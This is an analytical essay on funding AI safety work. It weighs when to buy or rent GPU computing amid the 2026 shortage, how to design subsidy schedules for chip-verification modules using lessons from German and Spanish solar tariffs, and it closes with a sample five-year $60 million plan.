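Demand for computing grew rapidly in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a chat, and also to image and video generation. Sales at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rose from a yearly rate of $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. The udn report suggests another cause, the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises.

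Supply could not keep up with demand. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and Ornn noted in March that at least one had already sold its entire 2026 output. Ordinary memory became scarce too, with contract prices heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their parts costs had risen, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres, which worsened the shortage. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

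IntuitionLabs reports an analysis of purchase orders for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. The rack costs about $5.7 million to buy and install and $240,000–410,000 a year to run, or $2.60–2.90 per GPU-hour of use if the chips are busy 80–90% of the time. In November, Sarı found a median posted rent of $5.02 per GPU-hour for reserved time on the B300, the closest equivalent for rent, so owners may be charging nearly twice their cost. The comparison is rough because the rack and the rented servers are different machines, and owners also have to pay for capital.

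If rents are so far above costs, new suppliers should eventually bring them down. A funder might therefore decide to wait, but we don't know when rents will fall. SemiAnalysis predicted in spring that rents were more likely to rise than fall, and the autumn figures support this, though the firm has an interest in the market because it also helps arrange rentals.

During a shortage, buyers may also be unable to get chips at the listed price. In Sarı's November data, sellers confirmed that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings, though many other listings gave no stock information. In spring, SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, a plausible order for a safety laboratory, and half had none. The clearest case comes from China, where export controls restrict supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes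 a buyer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per server in September, well above the going rate, and still could not find any to rent for three months.

### Paying to use a model instead of a chip

In many safety experiments, researchers send questions to a company's model and pay for each token, a chunk of text of about a word or less, instead of renting chips. Token prices follow two opposite trends.

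*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price of running AI models on tests of science questions, competition mathematics and software repair from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the cheapest listed price at the time. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because new models were larger and reasoned at greater length before answering.

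An experiment that costs $10,000 today might cost $1,000–2,000 next year on an equally capable model, and $30,000–180,000 on the best model available then. If the research question doesn't require the newest model, waiting is worthwhile unless the research would lose more than about 80% of its value in a year. A programme that tests every leading model at release can't wait, so it needs a fast-growing budget or progressively shorter tests.

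Both trends are uncertain as forecasts. On the science test, prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the weakest models and 31 a year for the strongest. The software test had only 21 data points. The data end in November 2025, before rents rose sharply, so the part of the fall that came from cheaper hardware may have shrunk or reversed since. The frontier trend matters more for safety research because people there most want to know how the newest models behave.

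### Who bears the price risk

A laboratory that receives $1 million in January and spends it in October gets 26% fewer hours of computing time than it planned for. If the funder promises 500,000 hours instead, the funder has to find another $350,000. With a cash grant, the laboratory takes the loss when rents rise and gains when they fall, whereas with a promise of hours the funder does.

| Form of support | If rents rise | If rents fall |
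| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar grant | The laboratory gets fewer hours | The laboratory gets more hours |
| Grant in chip-hours | The funder pays more | The funder pays less |
| Capacity reserved at a fixed price | The provider misses out on the higher rent | The funder overpays until the contract ends |
| Owned cluster | The owner's hours cost the same as before, and its chips gain value | The owner could have rented for less, and its chips lose value |
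| Reserve of dollars for later | The reserve buys fewer hours | The reserve buys more hours |

Dollar grants are the most flexible and suit laboratories whose needs change, since the laboratory can switch to a cheaper chip, a cheaper seller or a smaller experiment. Researchers know best how quickly their work is losing value, so they can apply the postponement rule themselves. But if the price of renting chips jumps, a laboratory that planned one large experiment on a fixed grant may be unable to run it.

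A grant in chip-hours protects the laboratory from price risk, and it suits a government that owns the machines. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and Britain's AI Research Resource both allocate computing time, and Ornn reports that India is building a national pool of more than 38,000 GPUs. Rents don't affect the cost of running such machines, but they do affect the income the government gives up by not renting them out. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025 for safety research, combined cash grants with cloud credits. A credit for a sum of money leaves the price risk with the laboratory, as cash does, and also ties the laboratory to one seller.

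Reserving capacity fixes the price, but the laboratory pays for every hour whether or not it uses the chips. A one-year contract for 64 H100s covers about 561,000 hours. At Sarı's November medians, reserved time cost $3.26 an hour and on-demand time $3.92, so reserving is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than 83% of the time. The medians come from different sets of providers, so a funder should ask one provider for both prices. Small teams seldom keep chips that busy, but a funder could reserve a block and share it among several laboratories. Providers usually want about a quarter of the money in advance for contracts of three months or longer, and in 2026 they could insist on longer terms. Anyone who signed for several years in 2023 at $3 an hour was paying well over the market rate by 2025.

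Owning a cluster makes sense when the research will stay valuable for a long time. IntuitionLabs cites prices of $250,000–320,000 for a server with eight H100s, so $1 million buys three or four servers. If they are busy 85% of the time, they provide about 180,000–240,000 hours a year, compared with 365,000 hours at once from renting at October's $2.74. Over five years the owned chips deliver more than twice as many hours, but the later hours are worth less:

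- If the research loses 10% of its value a year, the owned chips are worth 730,000–980,000 of today's hours, at least twice as much as renting.
- If it loses 50% a year, they are worth only 350,000–460,000, about the same as renting or slightly more.

These figures leave out electricity, space, repairs and staff. Including them would probably make renting the better choice in the second case. The owner can recover part of the money by selling or renting out the chips, which was unusually easy in 2026. IntuitionLabs cites a report that the cloud company CoreWeave renewed H100 contracts from 2022 at 95% of their original price.

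### How much to keep for later

A funder may want to save money for a critical period, perhaps the last year or two before AI can do most human work, when safety experiments might be most useful. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to decide how quickly to spend in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

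*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who tries to maximise the probability that humanity builds AGI safely. Spending adds to a stock of safety research and a stock of influence over AI developers, and each additional dollar adds less than the one before. Unspent capital grows, and the date of AGI is uncertain. The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a sign shortly before AGI that reveals when it will arrive. Once the alarm occurs, the funder wants to spend all the remaining money.

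Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time, though that figure is now four years old. In most cases the best schedule did 5–15% better than spending only the interest. Because that gain is fairly small and many of the model's inputs are uncertain, the finding that funders were spending too slowly is more useful than any particular rate.

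A funder can apply the model to computing by treating a falling price as extra interest. When computing gets 33% cheaper a year and money earns 3%, a fund measured in chip-hours grows by 54% a year, which is a strong reason to save. Between January and late October 2026, the same fund would have shrunk by 24%. A funder who set a spending rate by assuming the 33% annual price fall would have saved far too much.

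*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a 2% yearly discount rate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the paper thought this far too high if it represents the chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. The objection is reasonable, since a 2% yearly risk would add up to a 64% chance of such a catastrophe within 50 years. A lower rate would favour spending somewhat later.

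The same commenter was surprised that spending peaks after the most likely year for AGI, and asked whether this disproves the model. I don't think it does, because the most likely year can be early even if AGI will probably come later. If 2030 is the likeliest year with a probability of 10%, there may be a 70% chance that AGI comes after it, and a funder whose capital is growing has good reason to keep money for those years. But a late peak is a gamble that AGI won't arrive early, when the least safety research will exist.

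In another comment on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader asked for a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws all the uncertain inputs at random many times and finds the best schedule for each draw. This would show whether the advice to spend faster still holds when several inputs are wrong at once. The simulation would take a lot of computing, so the reader suggested 100 or 1,000 draws.

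*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* addresses the same problem with a simpler model, in which donors choose their spending once per decade over two centuries. After AGI arrives, their benefit is proportional to the logarithm of their remaining capital. Ten-year steps make the calculation manageable but are too coarse to help a funder choose between 2027 and 2028.

Waiting for the fire alarm is a bigger problem for computing than for other safety spending, because if a funder can recognise the alarm, AI companies probably can too, and they will be trying to rent the same chips. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an alarm comes early enough to act on, and that money left over when AGI arrives is worthless. Ignoring interest, saving is justified only if an hour bought after the alarm is worth at least four times as much as an hour today. If rents triple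 after the alarm, it has to be worth twelve times as much. The Chinese buyer's experience suggests that there may be no chips for sale at any price.

A reserve of chips avoids this risk better than a reserve of dollars. The funder could own a cluster, or hold a long contract, and rent most of it to others on short terms until it needs the chips itself. SemiAnalysis reports that some renters already sublet parts of their clusters. The funder could also pay a provider each year for the right to take over a set number of chips at an agreed price. It would have to negotiate that deal privately, because there was no liquid market for hedging the price of computing as of March, according to Ornn, which wants to build one. Shares in chip companies are a poor substitute for chips. Nvidia's stock fell 7.6% in less than a month during the autumn sell-off, while rents for its chips were still far above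 their January level.

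## Announcing the schedule, watching it and changing it

A funder who fixed a five-year budget for computing in January 2026 would have wanted to revise it by the autumn, because computing rents had risen instead of falling. Verification hardware prices will probably bring surprises too, since nobody has a record of them. So the funder needs a way to change a subsidy after announcing it. But if buyers think the funder may change it, they will act on their own expectations instead of the announcement.

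### Why buyers may not believe the schedule

In the version of the earlier 100-buyer example where the module gets $200 cheaper next year, fifty willing buyers need $100 to buy this year and fifty reluctant ones need $400. The funder announces a subsidy of $190 this year and nothing next year. A willing buyer who waits would come out $100 ahead next year, which is worth $90 today, so $190 is just enough to make that buyer buy now. The funder spends $9,500 on the fifty willing buyers.

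A year later the reluctant buyers need only $200 each. If a module is worth more than that to the funder, the funder gains by going back on the announcement and offering them $200. The total cost is then $19,500, which is $9,000 less than if the funder had announced the true path of $370 and then $200. The whole saving comes from paying less to the willing buyers, who bought without knowing about the second subsidy.

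If the willing buyers expect this, waiting is worth $270 to them and buying now is worth $90, so they wait, as does everyone else. The funder then pays all 100 buyers $200 each next year and gets 50 of the modules a year late.

Langer and Lemoine call the ideal schedule "dynamically inconsistent" because the funder sets the later subsidy partly to influence earlier buyers, and that reason disappears once those buyers have acted. They assume in their calculations that the funder keeps to the schedule anyway, and defend this by noting that regulators in many US states followed the solar schedules they had announced. Those schedules rested on legislation and ran for less than ten years. A foundation's schedule has no legislation behind it, and the board can change it at the next meeting.

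A refund clause can partly substitute for a law. Under such a clause, the funder promises by contract to pay every earlier buyer the full amount of any unannounced increase in the subsidy. If the funder raised next year's subsidy from nothing to $200, a willing buyer who takes $190 now would receive another $200, and so would be exactly as well off as by waiting. The buyer's expectations about next year's subsidy therefore no longer matter. The clause also makes it expensive to break the announcement, because reaching 50 reluctant buyers would cost $20,000 instead of $10,000. The funder can still raise the subsidy if the modules turn out to be worth $400 each.

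### What should trigger a cut

The funder can respond to surprises and still keep its commitments if it announces a rule for changing the subsidy. The usual triggers are a date, a number of units sold, a measured fall in cost, and the amount of money left. Langer and Lemoine note that, without surprises, a schedule based on dates would be equivalent to one based on units sold, because the funder could convert one into the other. The choice between them matters only when sales or costs differ from the forecast.

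| The subsidy falls when | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A set date arrives | Buyers can plan around it | It falls even if nobody has bought anything |
| Buyers have installed a set number of units | Spending slows if demand surges | One large order can use up a whole step |
| The measured cost has fallen | The buyer's price stays steady | A dominant supplier controls the measurement |
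| The budget is nearly gone | Total spending has a limit | Support can end overnight |

Suppose a funder offers a $400 subsidy per module, expects 10,000 sales in the first year, and then plans to cut the subsidy to $300. It could make the cut at the end of the year or after 10,000 sales. If buyers want 20,000 modules that year, the subsidy costs $8 million under the first rule and $7 million under the second. If they want only 5,000, the first rule cuts the subsidy even though sales are half what the funder expected, while the second keeps it at $400.

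Tying the subsidy to cost seems the most direct answer to an uncertain cost trend, but it requires audited production costs or an index of parts prices that the maker cannot influence. Leepa and Unfried (2013), in *Effects of a cut-off in feed-in tariffs on photovoltaic capacity*, simulated German solar support that followed panel prices, support that stayed constant and support that fell in a straight line. They concluded that such alternatives could suit the government's installation target better than the system Germany had. No single manufacturer could push up the measured price of solar panels to get a bigger subsidy, because many sell them worldwide, but the only maker of a guarantee processor could. If the funder promises to hold the buyer's price at $900, a maker who charges $1,100 brings in a $200 subsidy and one who charges $1,400 brings in $500, while the buyer pays the same.

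Most programmes end early if the budget runs out. Canada's subsidy for zero-emission vehicles was to run until 31 March 2025 or until the money ran out, according to Sadana and Zaccour. A funder who does the same should publish the remaining balance every week. Otherwise a company that has planned a retrofit for months may learn only when it applies that the money is gone.

Combining the triggers seems best for verification hardware. The subsidy can fall in steps as units are sold, with a budget to limit the total and audited costs used to correct the size of each step. But a few companies own most AI chips, so one of them could quickly buy all the units in a step, or hold back an order that would trigger a cut in the subsidy for its later orders. Limiting how much of each step one company can claim would reduce both problems.

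### Germany's volume rule

Germany has long adjusted its solar subsidy by formula. Since 2000 it has guaranteed owners of new solar panels a fixed price, the feed-in tariff, for the electricity they send to the grid over 20 years. A cut applies only to systems that start up after it, so a system's start date determines the price its owner receives.

By 2010 the tariff was falling more slowly than panel prices. The government had projected 5,000 megawatts of new panels that year, but owners connected 7,000, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Environment Minister Röttgen* (2011). Owners also hurried to beat each cut. PV Tech's *Germany's solar capacity increased by 3GW in first half of 2010* (2010) reported 85,000 applications between January and May and another 50,000 in June, about three times the earlier monthly rate.

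The government had meanwhile tied the size of the cuts to the amount of solar installed. PresseBox's *German PV Market* (2011) reports that the tariff would fall in January 2012 by 9%, plus 3 percentage points for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), or part of one, installed above 3.5 gigawatts in the year to September. Owners had installed about 5.2 gigawatts, so the cut was 15%.

For small roofs the new tariff was 24.43 cents per kilowatt-hour, which means the old one was about 28.7. A system that sent 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year to the grid would earn about €215 more each year, or roughly €4,300 over 20 years, if it started on 31 December instead of 1 January. Owners connected about 3,000 megawatts in December 2011, by the preliminary count in pv magazine's *Germany* (2012), compared with 3,350 in the first nine months of the year, according to pv magazine's *Germany releases updated PV installation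 figures* (2011).

The next cut, due in July 2012, depended on installations from October to April, and pv magazine reported that December's installations alone would have brought it to 15%. Each rush therefore made the next cut larger, which gave buyers more reason to rush again.

In *Responsive Adjustment of Feed-in Tariffs to Dynamic PV Technology Development*, Grau models weekly solar installations on small roofs. In the model, people install more when panels are more profitable, and they speed up projects to finish before a tariff cut. Among the designs under discussion in 2011, the one in force was the worst at reaching the government's yearly target, and flexible cuts at shorter intervals were the best. Fixed quarterly cuts would also have done better than the design in force that year, but they would have required a correct forecast of panel prices. Grau also notes that larger projects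 usually react more strongly to changes in support, which is a concern for anyone planning to subsidise data centres.

In early 2012 the German government tried to prevent a rush to install solar panels by cutting the feed-in tariff at short notice. PV Tech's *German government cuts FiT from March 9* reported cuts of 20–30%. According to the IEA's *2012 Amendment of the Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG 2012)*, politicians did not agree on the final version until the end of June, and it applied retroactively from 1 April. Anyone who installed panels in May therefore did so before knowing the final rules.

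The same reform replaced the large steps with a basic cut of 1% a month, or about 11.4% a year. The rate still depended on volume, ranging from zero to 2.8% a month, with the maximum applying if owners installed 7.5 gigawatts in a year, according to PV Tech's *Details of the controversial German Renewable Energy Act released*. Even 2.8% a month, or about 29% a year, gives owners little reason to hurry. At the July 2013 tariff of 15.07 cents, missing the deadline before a 1% cut cost the 5,000-kilowatt-hour system about €150 over 20 years, compared with €4,300 in the earlier case.

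The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reform of photovoltaics support proves a great success* (2013) reported that installations had dropped to 300–350 megawatts a month, within the target range of 2,500–3,500 a year. It also put the extra cost of each year's new systems at €300 million, down from €2.2 billion in 2010. The ministry was praising its own work. The monthly steps probably explain only part of these falls, because the government had also cut tariffs by up to 30% in 2012, which would have reduced installations anyway. In later years owners installed less than the government wanted, so small steps did not guarantee meeting the target.

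The lesson about rushes seems much firmer, because they happened before repeated cuts. A funder can apply it directly to retrofits. Suppose a $1,000 module gets 20% cheaper each year and the subsidy falls by $200 once a year. Buying a month early costs an owner about $20 in missed price falls and interest, so a $200 cut could lead owners to buy up to ten months earlier than planned. If the funder instead cuts the subsidy by about $17 a month, hardly anyone gains by buying early.

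Germany still hasn't solved the commitment problem. In 2013 the ministry expected support for new solar systems to end once the country had 52 gigawatts. Germany has long since passed that mark, but new small rooftop systems still got 7.70 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to pv magazine's *Einspeisevergütung für Photovoltaik-Anlagen sinkt ab August um ein Prozent* (2026). Hansen (2026) reported in *Regierung beschließt Umbau der Ökostrom-Förderung* that the cabinet voted in July 2026 to abolish the 20-year guarantee for new small rooftop systems from 2027. The draft still needed approval from parliament and the European Commission.

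In August, *SFV sieht keinen Vorzieheffekt beim Bau kleiner Photovoltaik-Anlagen* (2026) relayed a solar association's view that there was no sign of buyers rushing to install. By November a solar wholesaler had seen clearly higher orders for September and October, according to pv magazine's *Jahresendralley beim Photovoltaik-Zubau* (2026). The coalition then backed down, and taz's *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (2026) reported on 30 November that support for small systems would last another five years. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026) described the parties as still negotiating in early December, with an end-of-year deadline to avoid disrupting support in 2027. Some households may have hurried to escape a cut that will not happen, and more of them may wait the next time a minister announces one.

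### Cutting payments to people who have already bought

The German draft would leave existing systems on their promised tariff, as cash.ch's *Aus für fixe Solardachförderung und Einschnitte für Windkraft in Deutschland* explains. Spain, by contrast, cut payments to existing plants. In 2007 it promised new solar plants a high fixed price for their electricity, and in 2008 developers built so many that the bill alarmed the government. From 2010 Spain limited the hours for which existing plants could earn that price, and in 2013 it replaced the price with a return that officials set. Investors took dozens of claims to international arbitration, and Spain lost many of them.

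A government that cuts the payments it promised to existing solar plants saves money in the short run and loses hardly any electricity, because a solar plant costs very little to run once built. A verification funder that did the same would lose more. Owners who installed a module for the yearly payments may disconnect it when the payments stop, so the funder could lose coverage as well as its reputation.

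The possibility of such a cut makes companies ask for larger payments. In the earlier example, a company accepted $60 a year for five years in place of $200 upfront. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the funder will never make those payments, it will want about $86 a year. Putting the money in an account that the funder cannot withdraw from would bring the figure back to $60, and the funder could still withhold payment from an owner who unplugs the module.

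### Signs of trouble

A funder who waits for a yearly evaluation will notice most failures too late, though each shows up earlier in orders, prices or test results.

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers pause because they expect a higher subsidy | Enquiries continue but orders stop | Refund clause for unannounced increases |
| Buyers rush before a cut | Orders in the last weeks far exceed the usual rate | Small monthly steps, and a cap on units per buyer |
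| The subsidy pays for purchases that would have happened anyway | Owners who were refused money buy nearly as often as those who got it | Lower subsidy, and none for owners whom a law already binds |
| The supplier raises its price | The price rises after the announcement although parts cost the same | Price reports from before the announcement, and a ceiling price |
| The hardware goes out of date | New chips have no place to attach the module | A duty on the maker to supply upgrades |
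| The hardware proves insecure | Testers get in without leaving traces | Attack tests before payment, and money held back afterwards |

Suppliers have to start reporting their prices before the funder says anything in public. Once a supplier knows that a subsidy is coming, it can raise its price and then report the higher price as normal.

A cap can give buyers a reason to delay, because it means turning some of them away. *Additionality from Payments for Environmental Services with Technology Diffusion* (Pates and Hendricks, 2020) studies programmes that pay farmers to adopt greener methods. Many of these programmes pay only farmers who have not yet adopted the methods, and run out of money before paying everyone. A large US programme funded only about 36% of its applications between 2009 and 2013. A farmer who gets no money this year then has a reason to put off adopting a method that would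 have been worthwhile without the payment, in order to stay eligible.

The same could happen with modules. If a module costs $1,000 now and $800 next year, waiting saves an owner $280 at a discount factor of 0.9, so without a subsidy an owner would buy now if the module were worth more than $280 a year to them. If the funder offers $400 to 36% of applicants each year, an owner who misses out has a 36% chance of getting $400 next year, which is worth about $130 today. That owner will buy now only if the module is worth more than $410 a year. The programme therefore leads unsuccessful applicants who value the module at $280 to $410 a year to put off buying.

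Pates and Hendricks simulated 1,000 such decision-makers over 50 periods. A larger budget increased adoption up to a point, beyond which so many people put off buying in the hope of a payment that the programme achieved less. Raising the payment while keeping the budget fixed had the same effect. A funder can avoid most of this delay by letting applicants buy at once and stay in the queue for payment, though it will then pay more people who would have bought without a subsidy. It could instead bar rejected applicants from reapplying.

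### Estimating who would have bought anyway

A simple way to estimate the inframarginal share, meaning the share of subsidised purchases that would have happened anyway, is to compare applicants who got the money with those who didn't. Suppose 80 of 100 owners who receive a subsidy buy, and 30 of 100 who are turned down also buy. The inframarginal share then appears to be 30 out of 80, or 38%.

Pates and Hendricks show why that figure is probably too low. If 20 of the refused owners are delaying their purchase in the hope of a subsidy next year, 50 would have bought without the programme. The inframarginal share is then 50 out of 80, or 63%, and the subsidy caused 30 purchases instead of 50. The comparison is valid only if refused owners know they cannot get the subsidy later.

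Subsidy rates that change at a size threshold give another way to estimate how buyers respond. *Effects of Attribute-Based Regulation on Technology Adoption* (2018) used a change in the size classes that determine German solar tariffs. Where the change lowered the tariff on additional capacity, owners added about 29% less, so about 71% of the capacity did not depend on the difference. A verification funder could pay $700 per module at sites with fewer than 1,000 chips and $600 at larger ones, then compare sites just above and below the threshold. This would show how many owners needed the extra $100. It wouldn't show how many would have bought with no subsidy, and owners might split a site in two to get the higher rate.

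Neither method is much use for the five largest owners of AI chips, because five is too few for statistics. The funder has to look at each company's conduct instead. The best evidence is the company's past spending on security hardware and whether its board approved the purchase before the subsidy existed. A company that signed a purchase order before the announcement should get no subsidy for those units.

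### When hardware already paid for turns out to be insecure

Unlike a broken part, a security flaw affects every unit of the same design at once. Suppose a funder has paid $600 towards each of 10,000 modules, expecting each to do $300 worth of checking a year for five years. After one year, someone finds a way to fool them. If a firmware update fixes the problem within a month, the loss is small. If the flaw is in the hardware, the modules' checking is worth nothing for the remaining four years, and the $6 million subsidy buys $3 million of checking instead of $15 million.

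The funder can allow for this in advance. If there is a 10% chance each year that a flaw makes a module permanently useless, a module meant to last five years gives about 4.1 years of service on average, and its public benefit falls from $1,500 to about $1,230. If requiring the maker to supply upgrades halves that chance, the benefit rises to about $1,360. The funder could therefore pay up to $130 more per module to a maker who accepts this duty. But the duty is worth little if the maker can go bankrupt or abandon it, so the funder should hold back part of the price for two or three years and release it only if the design is still sound.

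Attack tests have to continue after the sale, because attackers improve. The funder also needs rules for what happens when a test attack succeeds. Publishing the details before there is a fix would help cheats, but keeping the flaw secret would leave a government relying on checks that no longer work. A reasonable rule is that the maker tells the verifying authority at once and the public later. Until the fix is in place, the authority should count the affected chips as unchecked.

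### A five-year plan for $60 million

Suppose a foundation has $60 million to spend on both verification hardware and safety computing from January 2027 to the end of 2031. The amounts below follow the earlier estimates where there are any.

| Stage | Years | Amount | Money released when | Stops if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark servers for location checks | 2027–31 | $6 million | Immediately | No government or chipmaker uses them by the end of 2028 |
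| Prototype of a retrofit module | 2027–29 | $30 million | In three equal parts, two of them after public demonstrations | A demonstration is more than six months late |
| Attack tests | 2030 | $2 million | The prototype works | Testers succeed twice, on the original and the repaired design |
| Subsidy for 30,000 modules | 2031 | $15 million | The design passes, a rule needs checking, and others have ordered too | Orders stall for six months |
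| Safety computing | 2027–31 | $5 million | $1 million each January | Laboratories leave more than half of it unspent |
| Reserve | Any | $2 million | Costs fall more slowly than planned | |

The $30 million matches IFP's programme, which ends with a prototype. Someone else would have to pay for a production line, and no manufacturer will build one for 30,000 modules alone. The foundation's order therefore depends on other orders, most plausibly from a government. If none has arrived by the end of 2030, the foundation should spend the $15 million on safety computing instead, where it would buy about 5.5 million H100-hours at October 2026 prices. The foundation should write this rule down in 2027, because by 2030 the people running the programme will have spent four years on it and will find reasons to continue.

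The subsidy per module falls in five steps of 6,000 units each, from $600 to $550, $500, $450 and $400. If a module costs $1,000 at the start and $800 at the end, the buyer pays about $400 throughout and gains nothing by waiting. No company can claim more than 2,000 modules from any step. The foundation should pay only for complete sites, because inspectors could test whether the system works in a few fully equipped data centres, but not with 30,000 modules scattered across the world's AI chips.

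If the cost falls half as fast, to $900 instead of $800, the original steps would raise the buyer's price from $400 to $500, and sales would probably stall at the third or fourth step. The published rule should therefore set each cut equal to the fall in the maker's audited cost, up to $50. The final subsidy would then be $500 a module, and subsidising 30,000 modules would cost $16.5 million. The reserve covers the extra $1.5 million and also limits what a maker can gain by overstating its costs.

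Slower progress changes the computing grants more. If computing gets cheaper by about 17% a year instead of 33%, waiting is worthwhile only for research that loses less than about 19% of its value in a year, down from 35%. More projects should then go ahead immediately, so the foundation should bring forward part of the grants planned for 2030 and 2031.

If, in 2028, a government orders all large data centres on its territory to install approved modules from 2031, the foundation should cancel the subsidy for their owners, since they would have to buy anyway. Nobody will have bought a module by then, so cancelling would break no promise to a past buyer. The 2027 announcement should still say that owners covered by such a law will lose the subsidy, because they may otherwise lobby to delay the law until the subsidy has paid out.

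The prototype would become more urgent, since owners would need something to install by 2031. The foundation could move $10 million of the freed money to a second manufacturer that builds to the same open design, so that owners required to buy would have a choice of supplier. The other $5 million could go to owners the law doesn't cover, such as small operators and data centres in other countries. A narrower law, such as the Chip Security Act, would affect only the landmark servers, and the plan already releases the money for those at the start.
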